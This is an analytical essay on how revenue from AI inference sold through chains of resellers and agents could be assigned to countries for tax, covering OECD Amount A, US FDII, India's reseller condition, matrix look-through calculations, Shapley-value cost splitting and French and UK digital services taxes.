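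VAT can safely use the direct buyer's location because the later sales carry the tax forward to France. A tax on profit has no later step that corrects the location, so the choice between taxing the buyer and looking through to the end user matters much more.

### How Amount A assigns revenue to countries

The OECD's *Multilateral Convention to Implement Amount A of Pillar One* contains the detailed sourcing rules that governments worked out for Amount A, a plan to let market countries tax part of the largest companies' profits. The plan stalled before it took effect. It would have applied to groups with more than 20 billion euros of revenue, and would have divided a quarter of each group's profit above 10 percent of revenue among countries in proportion to the revenue arising in each.

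If the model company made 9 euros of profit on its 30 euros of revenue, the first 3 euros of profit would be excluded. The sourcing rules determine which country may tax a quarter of the remaining 6 euros, or 1.50 euros. A country gets a share only if the group's yearly revenue there reaches 1 million euros, or 250,000 euros if the country's GDP is below 40 billion.

A company first sorts its revenue into classes by the "ordinary or predominant character" of the transactions, whatever legal form they take. Each class has its own principle for where revenue arises. Revenue from online advertising, for example, arises where the viewer is, and revenue from repairing a machine arises where the machine is. Neither inference nor cloud computing has its own class. Both would normally fall under "any service not described" elsewhere in the list, and revenue from those services arises where they are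 used.

The same principle applies to a licence for intangible property that supports a service. If the reseller ran its own copy of the model and paid a royalty for the weights, the 30 euros would still be assigned to the place where customers use the reseller's service. The disputed classification of the payment as a royalty or a service fee can move income between countries under US law, but it would hardly matter here.

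The company then needs a reliable indicator, which is a piece of information that shows the place of use. The convention lists suitable indicators for each class. A listed indicator still has to pass a test of reliability, and there are three main ways to do so:

- The company already relies on the information for commercial purposes or to meet a legal obligation.
- An outside company that collected the information for its own purposes confirms it.
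- Two listed indicators point to the same country.

The company may use an allocation key, such as each country's share of world GDP, only when it has no reliable indicator. It must show that it took reasonable steps to find one and leave out countries where it could not reasonably have had sales, for example because the law forbids them.

### Cloud services sold to businesses

For most customers of a cloud service, the listed indicators are the billing address, the user profile and the country code of the telephone number. The list includes IP addresses for advertising but not for cloud services. A bank in Luxembourg that buys AI access would therefore usually count as a Luxembourg customer, even if most of its staff work in France and Germany.

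The rules are stricter for large customers, meaning those that bring in more than 100 million euros a year, or more than 20 million if they are among the seller's 200 biggest. For these customers, the seller must look for the customer's own report of where it uses the service, or for a contract that names the place of use.

If neither is available, a headcount key divides the revenue among countries. The key uses published totals from the country where the customer's parent company is resident, rather than the customer's own staff numbers. These totals show where all large groups based in that country have their employees. For example, if 5 percent of the employees of large Luxembourg-based groups work in France, France receives 5 percent of the revenue from a large Luxembourg bank, even if 30 percent of that bank's own staff work there.

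### Where the look-through stops

The convention has separate rules for a business that buys a service on the condition that it is solely for resale. The seller looks past this reseller to the final customer. The seller can rely on reports from the final customer or the reseller about where the service is used. It can also use the reseller's location if the contract restricts the reseller to that country or there are other good reasons to think the reseller's customers are there.

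These rules do not apply if the buyer uses the service as an input to a different good or service. The US cloud reseller sells plain access to the model, so the model company looks through it to the Irish orchestrator. The orchestrator uses that access to build a travel plan, which is a different service, so the model company does not look through the orchestrator to its customer. The reseller has the orchestrator's billing address and could report it, and the 30 euros would arise in Ireland.

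The table compares the approaches for every sale in the chain, as if Amount A covered companies of all sizes.

| Sale | Price (euros) | Direct buyer | Full look-through | Amount A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| App company to traveller | 100 | France | France | France |
| Orchestrator to app company | 60 | Germany | France | Germany, or France if the app company only resells the plan |
| Reseller to orchestrator | 40 | Ireland | France | Ireland |
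| Model company to reseller | 30 | United States | France | Ireland |

The exception for inputs makes the rule workable because the model company never has to find out the traveller's country. But it also means that France can tax a share of the model company's profit only if every business between the company and the traveller does nothing but resell.

AI companies often add only a little to what they buy. A French phone company that sells a chatbot under its own brand and forwards every question unchanged is a reseller. If it adds a paragraph of instructions to each question, or a search of its own help pages, it has some claim to be selling a different service, even if the same customers are asking the same questions. The convention requires companies to classify by substance, but it doesn't specify how much a buyer must add to count as more than a reseller.

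The word "solely" causes another problem when a cloud company both resells a model and uses it in its own products. If one contract covers both, the purchase is not solely for resale, and the cloud company is treated as an ordinary large customer. Unless a report or contract names the place of use, the model company would have to allocate the revenue by where American multinationals have their employees. Separate contracts with separate prices would probably avoid this.

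If a pure reseller reports nothing and its own location does not indicate where the end users are, the revenue is divided among countries in proportion to GDP, regardless of how much people in each country used the model. France produces roughly 3 percent of world GDP and would receive about 90 cents of the 30 euros. Ireland would get about 15 cents and the United States about 7.50 euros.

The convention excludes resale within a group because it starts from the group's consolidated accounts, which leave out sales between its own companies. If one group owned both the model and the cloud, only the 40-euro sale to the orchestrator would have to be assigned to a country.

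If the cloud company runs a marketplace that arranges the sale instead of reselling, the model company's 40 euros arise in Ireland, where its customer is. The cloud company's 10-euro fee is for online intermediation, which the convention splits equally between the buyer's country and the seller's, so Ireland and the United States would each get 5 euros.

### Independent distributors of goods

The convention gives sellers of goods more help when a distributor doesn't tell them where the goods go. Suppose a manufacturer sells 100 euros of laptops through a single American distributor and does not know where the laptops end up. The convention assigns the first 5 euros of revenue to lower-income countries in proportion to their consumption. It assigns 85 percent of the other 95 euros, or 80.75 euros, to the United States as the distributor's country, and the remaining 14.25 euros to the rest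 of the world in proportion to consumption.

The 85 percent rule assumes that a distributor sells mostly in its own country. If the manufacturer has reason to think that most of the laptops leave the United States, consumption shares replace the rule. There is no such assumption for services, and the United States would keep only its GDP share, about 25 euros in 100. That may be sensible for AI, since a cloud reseller can serve customers in other countries without shipping anything.

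The convention also traces revenue from components further down the supply chain than revenue from services. A maker of phone chips sources its revenue to the countries where the finished phones reach their buyers, however many manufacturers are in between. Revenue from inference used in a travel plan is traced only as far as the business that bought the inference. A model installed on the phone might count as a component, because the convention allows digital content to be one. The phone's owner could then count as the final customer for an answer that the phone produces, but not for one that a travel app buys from a data centre.

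### The business case for VAT records

Business Roundtable, an association of more than 200 chief executives of American companies, wanted simpler rules. In its comments on the 2022 draft, it asked the OECD to build on the VAT guidelines, which companies and tax officials already know. It considered VAT indicators the best way to source services to both consumers and businesses.

The association's objections were mostly practical. A seller may not be able to tell whether a customer is buying for work or for private use. The employee who signs a contract may not know how many staff the customer has in each country, or may not want to share the figures. For cloud services, the association wrote, companies may have "limited or no data" on where a business customer uses them. It suggested using the location data that providers already collect to prevent fraud, or the billing address if they have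 no location data. The association speaks for companies that might have had to pay the tax, but it is right about the lack of data, at least for requests that agents send.

The convention text that governments published in 2023 partly met the association's requests. Records that a company keeps to meet a legal obligation can pass the reliability test, which would seem to cover VAT records. The headcount key relies on government statistics, so a customer does not have to provide its own figures. The association got less on other points, such as the revenue threshold above which a country can tax. It had asked for 10 million euros, and the text sets the threshold at 1 million.

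VAT records and a look-through rule usually lead to the same country for sales to consumers, but not for sales to resellers. VAT treats the reseller as the customer, so the VAT rule would place the 30 euros in the United States. Using VAT indicators for every sale would turn Amount A into a direct-buyer rule. That rule is harmless in VAT because the reseller's later sales are taxed too, but Amount A has no such later step.

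### The US deduction for foreign-derived income

The United States already considers where its own companies' users are, and gives the companies a tax deduction if the users are abroad. Section 250 of the U.S. tax code, *Foreign-derived deduction eligible income and net CFC tested income*, lets an American corporation deduct 33.34 percent of its foreign-derived income. According to Bloomberg Tax's *Final FDII Regulations Reduce Some Documentation Burdens and Delay Applicability Date*, this income is the part of the corporation's eligible income that comes from foreign-derived sales and services, minus the related costs.

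The deduction lowers the tax rate on this income from the 21 percent corporate rate to about 14 percent. If all 9 euros of the model company's profit qualified, its tax would fall from 1.89 euros to 1.26.

Inference fits the regulations' definition of an electronically supplied service. The IRS's *Chief Counsel Advice 202436009* (2024) describes this as a service delivered mainly over a network, whose value to the end user comes mainly from automation or electronic delivery. The definition includes on-demand network access.

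For such a service, the regulations treat a consumer as located wherever the device is. The seller can rely on the IP address, or on the billing address if it cannot locate the device after reasonable efforts. The traveller with a phone in Milan would count as in Italy instead of France, but this wouldn't matter to an American seller, because the deduction depends only on whether the customer is outside the United States.

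A business customer is treated as located where it accesses the service, and the seller can again use IP addresses to find that location. This works well for employees who log in from their desks but less well for agents. If the Irish orchestrator ran its agents on rented servers in Virginia, the addresses could make it look like an American customer, and an American seller might lose the deduction.

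Section 250 treats resale differently for goods and services. A company that sells goods to a foreign distributor has to show that the end users are outside the United States, for example with a contract that forbids resale in the United States. Under the rule on domestic intermediaries, a service to an unrelated American business does not count as foreign-derived, even if that business uses it to serve foreigners.

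The model company therefore cannot claim the deduction on its 30 euros, although the traveller is French and the next buyer is Irish. The reseller can claim the deduction on its own profit because its customer is in Ireland. If the cloud company ran a marketplace instead, the model company would sell to the orchestrator for 40 euros and could claim the deduction itself. The contract determines the tax in both cases, and no proof about the traveller would help the model company when it sells to the reseller.

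The evidence a seller must keep also depends on who the buyer is. A 2019 draft of the regulations required specific documents for every kind of sale. The Federal Register's *Deduction for Foreign-Derived Intangible Income and Global Intangible Low-Taxed Income* (2020) records that some commenters wanted to use market research, statistical sampling or economic modelling instead, which the draft allowed for interchangeable goods. The final version dropped this requirement for goods sold directly to end users and for general services to consumers, though companies must still keep ordinary tax records.

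According to Fenwick's *The FDII Final Regulations Are Here*, sellers still need specific types of information to show the foreign use of goods sold to buyers other than end users and the foreign location of services sold to businesses. Most sales in an AI chain are between businesses, so the relaxed rules for sales to consumers help the app company more than the model company.

### India's reseller condition

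India's 2026 budget exempts a foreign cloud company that uses an Indian data centre from Indian tax on its global cloud income until 2047. To qualify, the company must buy the data-centre services from an Indian company and serve Indian users through an Indian reseller, so that there is always a buyer in India. Press Information Bureau's *Budget 2026–27 Sets the Stage for India as a Global Hub* (2026) presents the measure as a way to attract data centres.

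India still taxes the profits of the two Indian companies. The government proposed a safe harbour of 15 percent on cost for data centres that belong to the same group as the foreign company. A safe harbour is a profit margin that officials accept without a detailed check.

Suppose the model in the travel example ran in Mumbai instead of Norway, in a data centre belonging to the model company's Indian subsidiary. If running it cost 8 euros, the subsidiary would charge 9.20, and India would tax a profit of 1.20. The rest of the model company's 30 euros would be exempt.

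A customer who lives in India would also have an Indian reseller. The reseller might buy access for 30 euros and sell it for 40, and India would tax its profit on the 10-euro margin. India would collect less if the reseller paid 38. The reseller condition therefore ensures that a taxable company exists in India, but not that it earns much.

The wording of the condition changed between the bill and the act. The bill, as TaxGuru reproduces it, required "all sales" to users in India to go through the reseller. The act, according to PwC, applies the condition to sales "to the extent the users are located in India". The new wording seems to let a company divide a single contract, so that if a fifth of a global bank's staff were in India, only a fifth of its purchase would have to go through the Indian reseller.

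Neither source's version of the condition makes clear whether a "user" is the foreign company's own customer or someone further down the chain. International Tax Review's *Rewiring digital nexus* describes the condition as covering services to "Indian customers", which suggests the direct customer. Suppose the German travel app has a subscriber in Mumbai. If "user" means the direct customer, the subscriber has no effect on the American model company, but if it means the end user, part of the model company's sale to the US cloud reseller should have gone through an Indian company.

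The second reading would be hard on the model company, which has no way of knowing about the subscriber. The company must meet all the conditions, so it could lose the whole exemption by breaking one. The first reading is easier to follow, but it would let a foreign company reach Indian users through a foreign app maker without involving an Indian reseller.

India has since made the exemption easier to get, though the reseller condition remains. The original conditions required the government to approve each foreign company by name. TaxGuru's *The Taxation and Other Laws (Amendment) Bill, 2026* (2026) dates the introduction of an amending bill to 4 August, and Corpseed's *Taxation and Other Laws Amendment Act 2026* lists the removal of that requirement among the amendments.

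### Platforms and agents that shop or pay

Some consumption tax rules determine who counts as the seller, whatever the contract says. The EU's VAT regulation presumes that a platform involved in selling an electronic service has bought and resold it. The platform can rebut this by naming the actual provider as the seller in its contracts and on its receipts, but not if it authorises the charge to the customer or the delivery, or sets the general terms.

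The company behind the subscription site OnlyFans challenged the rule. It kept 20 percent of what fans paid to creators and had accounted for VAT only on that share, while the British tax authority wanted VAT on the whole payment. The EU's Court of Justice upheld the rule in 2023.

Aleksandra Bal of Stripe, writing in Bloomberg Government's *Artificial Intelligence Goes Shopping, Creates Tax Challenges* (2026), applies these rules to AI agents that shop. An AI system is not a legal person and cannot owe tax, so any duty falls on the company that operates it. Bal decides whether that company is the seller by how much of the sale it controls. It probably is if its app takes the order and authorises the payment, but probably not if the app only compares offers and sends the customer to a merchant's own checkout page.

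For example, the traveller's app might offer a 10-euro audio guide from a Spanish company and keep a 1-euro commission. If the traveller pays inside the app, the German app company counts as the seller and owes France 2 euros of VAT, calculated on the whole price instead of its commission. If the app only links to the Spanish company's website, the Spanish company owes France the same 2 euros.

Every US state with a sales tax has a similar law for "marketplace facilitators". Definitions vary, but a facilitator generally gives sellers a place to offer their products and collects the customer's payment, directly or indirectly. Bal argues that an agent showing a customer a few selected offers can meet the first condition without looking like a shop. A facilitator usually has to collect sales tax once its sales in a state pass a threshold, often around $100,000 or 200 transactions a year.

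The US laws cover more sales than the EU rules, which apply to electronic services, certain imports and some goods from sellers outside the EU. A US facilitator generally has to collect tax on all taxable sales through its platform, including sales by domestic sellers. If a shopping agent orders a lamp from a shop in the customer's state and takes the payment, the agent's operator may have to collect the tax. The EU rules that Bal describes do not cover a comparable sale by a French shop to a French customer.

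Both sets of rules suit an agent that a company offers to the public, because the agent stands between a buyer and a seller. When a business runs an agent for itself, the business is the buyer, as when the Lisbon shipping company's program books freight with the company's own account. The hard cases are services that let one company's agents hire another's. If such a service authorises each payment, the EU would presume that the service is the seller of every small job, and the service would need to know where each buyer is.

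The platform rules decide who must collect a consumption tax, not who earns the profit from the sale. A cloud marketplace could be the seller of an AI model for EU VAT while the model company is the seller in its own accounts and in its contract with the customer.

### Gross and net counting of partner sales

Sales through cloud partners are now large enough that counting them gross or net can change a company's reported size. News outlets reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's annualised revenue, which projects recent sales over a full year, was 70 billion dollars. Mills (2026) corrected the figure to 50 billion in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*. The higher number counted certain partner sales gross, as Anthropic does, because investors wanted to compare the two companies. US accounting rules allow both gross and net booking.

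If OpenAI received 20 percent of all these sales, as it does on Azure, the 20-billion-dollar gap would correspond to 25 billion dollars of customer spending, of which OpenAI counted 5 billion. This is a rough figure because, according to Semafor, the shares vary between partnerships.

Under direct-buyer sourcing, who counts as the seller affects both the amount of revenue and the country it is assigned to. If the cloud company is the seller, OpenAI's customer is the cloud company, and the rule assigns 5 billion dollars to the United States. If OpenAI is the seller, the rule divides 25 billion dollars among all the countries where customers bought access. Amount A takes its revenue figure from the group's audited accounts, though a tax authority could otherwise look only at the contracts.

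The accounting method would also change how much profit Amount A covers, because it applies only to profit above 10 percent of revenue. Suppose the model company makes 4 euros of profit on the travel job. If it books 30 euros of revenue, 1 euro of that profit is above 10 percent, and countries may tax a quarter of that euro. If it books 40 euros and treats the reseller's 10 euros as an expense, its profit is exactly 10 percent of revenue, so Amount A covers none of it.

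Anthropic is close enough to that line for the method to matter. Rijo reports that it made an operating profit of 974 million dollars on revenue of 11.555 billion in the second quarter of 2026, a margin of 8.4 percent. With the 6 to 10 percent drop in revenue that Axios reported, net booking would raise the margin to between 9.0 and 9.4 percent. If the partners' cut were a sixth of revenue, the margin would be 10.1 percent. The convention uses yearly profit before tax, with several adjustments, so one quarter's operating profit is an approximation.

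## Dividing one AI bill among countries when agents call each other

In the travel chain, each company has only one customer. Most intermediaries have many customers in several countries, and agents can also buy from each other, so some work may pass through the same company twice. A rule that looks through to end users then has to divide the model company's revenue among several countries. If every intermediary reports where the inference it buys ends up, a short calculation gives each country's share.

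### The calculation

Four sets of numbers describe the sales.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| d | The model company's direct sales to end users, by country |
| b | The model company's sales to each intermediary |
| Q | The share of each intermediary's inference that it sells on to each other intermediary |
| C | The share of each intermediary's inference that it sells to end users in each country |

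Each intermediary has one row in Q and one in C. Together the two rows add up to 1, because whatever the company doesn't sell to another intermediary goes to end users. (Inference that it uses itself counts as end use in its own country.)

Multiplying b by C gives the revenue that reaches end users through one intermediary. The revenue that passes through two is bQC, through three bQQC, and so on. The total is b(I + Q + Q² + …)C, where I is the identity matrix, the matrix counterpart of the number 1. For an ordinary fraction q, the series 1 + q + q² + … equals 1/(1 − q), and the matrix version works the same way:

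Revenue by country = d + b(I − Q)⁻¹C

The inverse (I − Q)⁻¹ exists as long as work from every intermediary can eventually reach an end user. If two agents sold only to each other, the series would not converge.

In a fictitious example, a model company sells 100 euros of inference, 40 directly to US users and 60 to an Irish orchestrator. The orchestrator sells half of its inference to French users and half to an agent company in Singapore. The Singapore company sells 80 percent of what it buys to Japanese users and 20 percent back to the orchestrator, which builds it into its own products.

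| Round | Orchestrator receives (euros) | To French users | To Singapore | Singapore to Japanese users | Singapore back to Ireland |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 30 | 30 | 24 | 6 |
| 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 2.4 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| All rounds | 66.7 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 26.7 | 6.7 |

The United States therefore gets 40 euros, France 33.3 and Japan 26.7. The model company's invoices show 40 euros for the United States and 60 for Ireland. Under Amount A, the 60 euros would also stay in Ireland, because the orchestrator uses the model as an input to a different service.

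The formula gives the same result in one step. With Ireland listed first, b is (60, 0), and the rows of Q are (0, 0.5) and (0.2, 0). The first row of the inverse is (1.11, 0.56), so 66.7 euros of work pass through Ireland and 33.3 through Singapore. Because 6.7 euros of work come back to the orchestrator, it handles more than it paid the model company for.

### The same method in other statistics

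Economists use almost the same calculation in input-output analysis, which Wassily Leontief developed to trace what industries buy from each other. Making cars takes steel, and making steel takes vehicles, so finding all the steel behind one car means adding up an endless series like the one above. Input-output analysis usually works backward from the final purchase to the inputs, while the AI calculation works forward from the model company's sale to the end users.

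In *Looking through conduit FDI in search of ultimate investors*, Casella (2019) applied the inverse to foreign direct investment, meaning stakes that give a company lasting influence over a business abroad. Companies often hold these stakes through a third country, which then appears in the statistics as the investor. In those statistics, Luxembourg and the Netherlands account for 41 percent of direct investment in Germany. When Germany counts by the country where the investment ultimately comes from, their share falls to 14 percent and the US share rises from 8 to 21 percent.

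Only fourteen countries published such figures, so Casella estimated them for more than 100. The estimate requires knowing which countries invest directly in each country and what fraction of each investor country's money is only passing through. It lowers Hong Kong's share of direct investment in China from 48 percent to 12 percent. National statistics offices already collect data on direct investors, but none collects data on what AI intermediaries sell to whom.

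### The assumption that use follows the shares

Casella treats the chain of investors as a Markov chain, a process in which the next step depends only on the current position. The AI calculation makes the same assumption, so when 6 euros' worth of work comes back from Singapore, the formula assigns half to French users and half to Singapore, the same split as in the orchestrator's overall sales.

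The orchestrator may have bought that work for a particular purpose. If it bought it all for French travel plans, France would get 36 euros and Japan 24. If it bought it all to improve what it sells to Singapore, France and Japan would each get 30. The formula's 33.3 and 26.7 lie between these results, and the true figures could be anywhere in that range.

Better records could replace the assumption. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026), a survey of methods for tracking what agents spend, describes logs that record which agent called which, so that a developer can assign costs to each agent. Such a log could show that a call to Singapore was for a French customer's plan. But it usually covers only one company's system, and the orchestrator can't see who ordered the work that Singapore sells to Japan. According to *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026), billing by tokens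 provides a common unit but no way to decide who pays when several agents collaborate.

For investment statistics, *Bridging the gap between immediate and ultimate investors*, by Wijayawardhana and Perez, proposes using company surveys and administrative records where they exist and a Markov chain to fill the gaps. A tax on AI revenue could similarly use records for traced sales and apply the formula only to the rest.

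### Why invoices do not determine the split

If the intermediaries' shares are unknown, the 60 euros could be divided in any way. The orchestrator might sell everything to French users, or it might sell everything to the Singapore company, which sells everything to Japanese users. The model company would send identical invoices in both cases, but France would get 60 euros in the first and nothing in the second. Auditing the model company more thoroughly wouldn't help, because its invoices would be correct either way.

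Partial information narrows the range. If the orchestrator reports that half of its inference goes to French users, but Singapore reports nothing, France gets at least 30 euros. The other 30 could belong to any country, including France.

The intermediaries' invoices are only a rough guide to the shares because they include profit margins and other work. Suppose the orchestrator charges its French users 100 euros in total and the Singapore company another 100. Half of its sales are French, but if the French plans needed 10 euros of inference and the Singapore jobs 50, the direct French share would be a sixth. The calculation therefore needs each company's inference costs by customer, which companies generally regard as confidential.

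### Hub countries in trade statistics

Trade statistics can't show the end users either. As in the travel chain, they record only sales between each seller and its direct buyer, so France would appear to import 33.3 euros of services from Ireland and nothing from the United States, even if the intermediaries added no margin.

Hebous and colleagues used computer services as a proxy to measure how much trade in digital services goes through hubs such as Ireland. The seven jurisdictions that keep the smallest share of the value of their IT exports supplied about 21 percent of recorded imports in 2005 and nearly 29 percent in 2023. Some of the seven create only 24 to 38 percent of the value of their IT exports at home, compared with 85 percent or more elsewhere. This gap is partly a result of choosing the seven for their low domestic share, but the growth in their share of imports is not.

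*Two Tales of Recent Globalization* (Keller and Vicard, 2026) examines 13 countries that researchers often class as tax havens, including Ireland, the Netherlands and Singapore. These countries produce 4 percent of world GDP. Their share of trade in "modern" services, such as finance, software and business services, rose from around 12 percent in the late 1990s to over 25 percent in 2023, while their share of goods trade stayed between 12 and 15 percent.

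Keller and Vicard describe one arrangement that produces such figures. A US digital company sells research services to its Irish affiliate, which holds the worldwide sales rights and exports the software to customers' countries. Keller and Vicard also cite evidence that more than half of French households' card spending on services from abroad goes to tax havens.

Neither set of figures separates routing for tax reasons from ordinary business, and Singapore and the Netherlands have large service industries of their own. The figures still show that a country's recorded imports of digital services are a poor guide to whose services its residents use. Using trade statistics to divide AI revenue among countries would give hubs a much larger share than their residents' share of use.

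### What the shares should count

An intermediary that pays the model company for each request can calculate the shares it reports by adding up the charges for each customer's work. Adding up tokens would be less accurate, since a leading model can cost 20 to 25 times as much per token as a small one, according to *Total Cost of Agency* (2026).

The choice is harder when a company rents computers and runs the model for many customers at once. Urista (2026), in *Who Pays for the KV Cache?*, compared ways of splitting the bill by running an open model on one Nvidia H100 chip for four made-up customers. One of them searched documents, sending long requests and receiving short answers. Its share of the bill was 16.5 to 18.9 percent when the bill was split by tokens, but 4.7 to 5.3 percent when it was split by the time that requests were in progress.

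In a related test on an ordinary processor, Urista found that reading a long request takes little time because the computer handles many tokens together, but it writes an answer one token at a time. The H100 test ran only once, for two minutes, at each of four traffic levels, so the exact gap could differ elsewhere. Urista says neither method gives a definitively correct split. If the search customer were the French part of the orchestrator's business, France's direct share of a 60-euro bill would be 7 to 8 euros higher if the bill were divided by tokens rather than by time.

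Combining several companies' records can introduce errors too. Urista simulated a month of AI spending by a company that had both its providers' bills and the log of its own gateway, the program that passes its requests to them. Adding the bills and the log together counted 11,815 dollars twice. A tax authority that added up reports from Ireland and Singapore would make a similar mistake, because the two companies handle 100 euros of work between them but the model company sold them only 60.

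### When locations get lost

Intermediaries could pass on the end user's country instead of reporting shares. If each company did so for 90 percent of requests, independently of the others, the country would still be known for 66 percent of requests after four handovers. To raise that to 95 percent, each company would have to pass on the country for almost 99 percent of requests.

The losses also fall unevenly. In the example, information about a direct French user's country has to be passed on once, from the orchestrator to the model company, while a Japanese user's has to be passed on at least twice. Counting the loop, the model company would learn the country for 29.4 of France's 33.3 euros and 21.2 of Japan's 26.7. If it divided the 9.5 euros of unknown origin in proportion to the known ones, France would get 34.9 euros and Japan 25.1. Countries whose users buy through longer chains lose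 revenue even when every company is equally careful.

Filling gaps by default can also make records look more complete than they are. In another of Urista's simulations, missing labels left 66 percent of a server bill without an owner. Using the next available label cut this to 4 percent, but it assigned 61 percent of the bill to "vllm", the name of a software package. An allocation key for untraced revenue can hide gaps in the same way, so a report should show how much of each country's figure comes from the key.

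### One call that serves two countries

Even complete records don't settle how to divide the cost of a call that serves customers in different countries. Suppose the orchestrator has a model read a long document once and uses the result for a customer in France and another in Japan. Separate calls would cost 9 cents for the French customer, who needs the whole document, and 6 cents for the Japanese customer, who needs only two-thirds of it. The shared call costs 9 cents, and three common rules divide that amount differently.

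| Rule | France (cents) | Japan (cents) |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| In proportion to the cost of serving each alone | 5.4 | 3.6 |
| Shapley value | 6 | 3 |

A party's Shapley value is the average amount it adds to the cost across every order in which the parties could join. If France comes first, it adds 9 cents and Japan adds nothing. If Japan comes first, it adds 6 cents and France adds 3. France's average is therefore 6 cents and Japan's is 3.

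*Airport Problems* (2014) surveys cases like this one, in which several users share a facility and the user who needs the most determines its cost. The standard example is a runway, since one long enough for the largest aircraft also serves the smaller ones. Under the Shapley value, the two customers split the first 6 cents of reading, which both need, and pay 3 cents each. France alone pays for the last 3 cents.

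One test is that nobody should pay more than their work would cost alone. Any share from 0 to 6 cents for Japan meets this test, so all three splits pass.

Data centres face the same question about electricity because they process many customers' requests together. In *JouleShare*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) took groups of eight requests and measured the energy for all 255 possible subsets to calculate each request's Shapley value. Measured against those values, splitting the energy by tokens assigned about a quarter of it to the wrong requests. The error was 5 to 11 percent for ordinary chats but reached 46 percent when they deliberately mixed long and short requests.

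They also trained a simple formula to predict the Shapley shares from token counts, treating input and output separately. It cut the average error to between 6 and 9 percent, so a provider could approximate the rule with little effort. But the measurements leave out the electricity a chip draws when idle, and a bill for rented computers has to cover idle time. Measuring every subset is also impossible for large groups, because a call that served 30 countries would have more than a billion subsets.

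### Dividing credit among agents

Researchers have tried to divide the credit for a result among agents, mostly to find out which ones are useful. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) uses the Shapley value because it gives equal credit to agents that contribute equally and none to an agent that changes nothing, and because the credits add up to the whole result. *Shapley-Coop* (2025) uses it to set payments between self-interested agents. In one example, one agent spends 1 so that another can earn 10. The second agent pays the first 5.5, which leaves each with 4.5.

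Jiang, Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, point out that an agent's contribution depends on when it acts and who uses its output, so removing it may change what every later agent does. Rerunning the job without each agent is also expensive, and the results vary from run to run. The paper instead uses a language model to read the record of one run and map which statements the final answer relied on. For three agents answering medical questions, this took 85.7 percent fewer calls than testing every subset of agents and ranked them in a similar order.

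Different readers can draw different maps, and Jiang and colleagues do not claim that any map is the true one. For a given map, their rules allow only one division of the credit.

In another example from Jiang and colleagues, five agents work on a job, but the final answer relies only on one agent's evidence and another's writing. The other three get no credit, although their work would still appear on the bill. For a tax on revenue, the cost of their work presumably belongs to the country of the customer who ordered the job, even though the answer didn't use it.

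### Whether any of the splits is the true one

Long before AI, accountants argued about how to divide costs that several products share. In *Financial Cost Allocations*, Callen (1977) reports that the accounting scholar Arthur Thomas called such divisions "incorrigible", meaning that no fact about the world could confirm or refute them. Callen replied that the Shapley value is the only valid method if accountants accept three principles. One is that projects with the same costs and revenues should get the same allocation.

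Callen's reply shows that choosing principles can settle the answer, but it does not refute Thomas's point about facts. Nothing in the steps of the 9-cent call makes 6 and 3 the right figures instead of 4.5 and 4.5. Young (1985), in *Cost Allocation*, also sees no objective basis for attributing common costs and says that methods must rest on ideas of fairness. Young favours the Shapley value and the nucleolus, a method that makes the smallest saving as large as possible. With two parties, the nucleolus also gives 6 and 3, because each then saves 3 cents compared with acting alone.

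Young suggests testing a principle of fairness by asking whether people with opposing interests would accept it voluntarily. People who share a cost want small shares, but countries that tax revenue want large ones. France would therefore argue for the Shapley value and Japan for equal shares. The limit on what each party should pay doesn't keep either country from getting too little.

The Shapley value also depends on who counts as a party. If ten French customers and one Japanese customer need the same call, and the parties are the two countries, Japan still gets 3 cents. If the parties are the eleven customers, they split the first 6 cents equally, and Japan gets about half a cent. When the retailer bought one 50,000-euro forecast for offices in ten countries, every office needed the whole forecast, so the Shapley value gives each country 5,000 euros, even if one has 40 percent of the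 staff. A law that adopted the method would still have to specify whether to divide the bill among countries, companies or people.

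## Digital services taxes: user location, repeated taxation and trade retaliation

Several European governments already divide large companies' revenue among countries by counting users. They do this through digital services taxes (DSTs) on online advertising, search and marketplaces. A DST is a percentage of revenue, so a company owes it even in a year when it makes a loss. Governments design DSTs to fall outside income tax treaties so that they can tax a company that has no office in the country. The French and UK laws show how counting users works and where it would fail if a government extended it to AI inference.

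### How the French and UK taxes work

France has charged a 3 percent digital services tax since 2019. According to Cole's *Taxing the Matchmakers*, the tax mainly covers digital intermediation and targeted advertising. Digital intermediation means running an online interface, such as a marketplace, where users can find and deal with one another. Targeted advertising uses data about people to decide which ads they see.

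A group owes France's digital services tax only if its worldwide revenue from the taxed services exceeds 750 million euros and the part attributable to France exceeds 25 million. Other revenue doesn't count towards these thresholds, so a company that sold 40 billion euros of inference and 500 million euros of advertising would owe nothing.

To find the taxable amount, France multiplies a listed service's worldwide revenue by a coefficient representing France's share of the service's use. For targeted advertising, the coefficient depends on how many viewers use a device in France, and for a marketplace, on how many transactions have a buyer or seller there. Suppose an advertising company earns 10 billion euros worldwide and 4 percent of its viewers are in France. France taxes 400 million euros and collects 12 million. It would collect the same amount if French viewers brought in only 2 percent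 of the revenue, because the coefficient is based on the number of viewers, not on what advertisers pay to reach them.

The UK charges a 2 percent tax on revenue from social media services, search engines and online marketplaces. A group pays if these services earn it more than £500 million worldwide and more than £25 million from UK users, and the first £25 million of UK revenue is exempt. A group with £125 million of UK revenue therefore owes £2 million. A UK user is a person who can reasonably be assumed to be normally in the UK, or a business established there.

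The French advertising test depends on where the device is and the UK test depends on where the person usually lives, so both countries can count the same user. If a Londoner uses a search engine during a weekend in Paris, France counts the device and the UK counts the person, so revenue from one ad can enter both tax bases.

Either test works only for a company that deals with the user directly. A search engine receives the phone's IP address, and a marketplace knows where to deliver a parcel. The model company in the travel chain has no record of where the traveller is, so a French coefficient for its inference would include no French users.

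### Which AI services the lists cover

AI is not mentioned in either list. The table shows how the definitions would apply to five ways of earning money from AI if the company passes the thresholds. A tax office could read some of the definitions differently.

| Source of revenue | France | UK |
|---|---|---|
| Paid inference through an API | No | No |
| Chatbot subscriptions | Probably not | Only if the chatbot counts as a search engine |
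| Targeted ads in a chatbot | Yes | Only if the chatbot counts as a search engine or social media service |
| Ads beside AI answers in a search engine | Yes, if targeted | Yes |
| Fees for arranging sales on a model marketplace | Probably | Probably |

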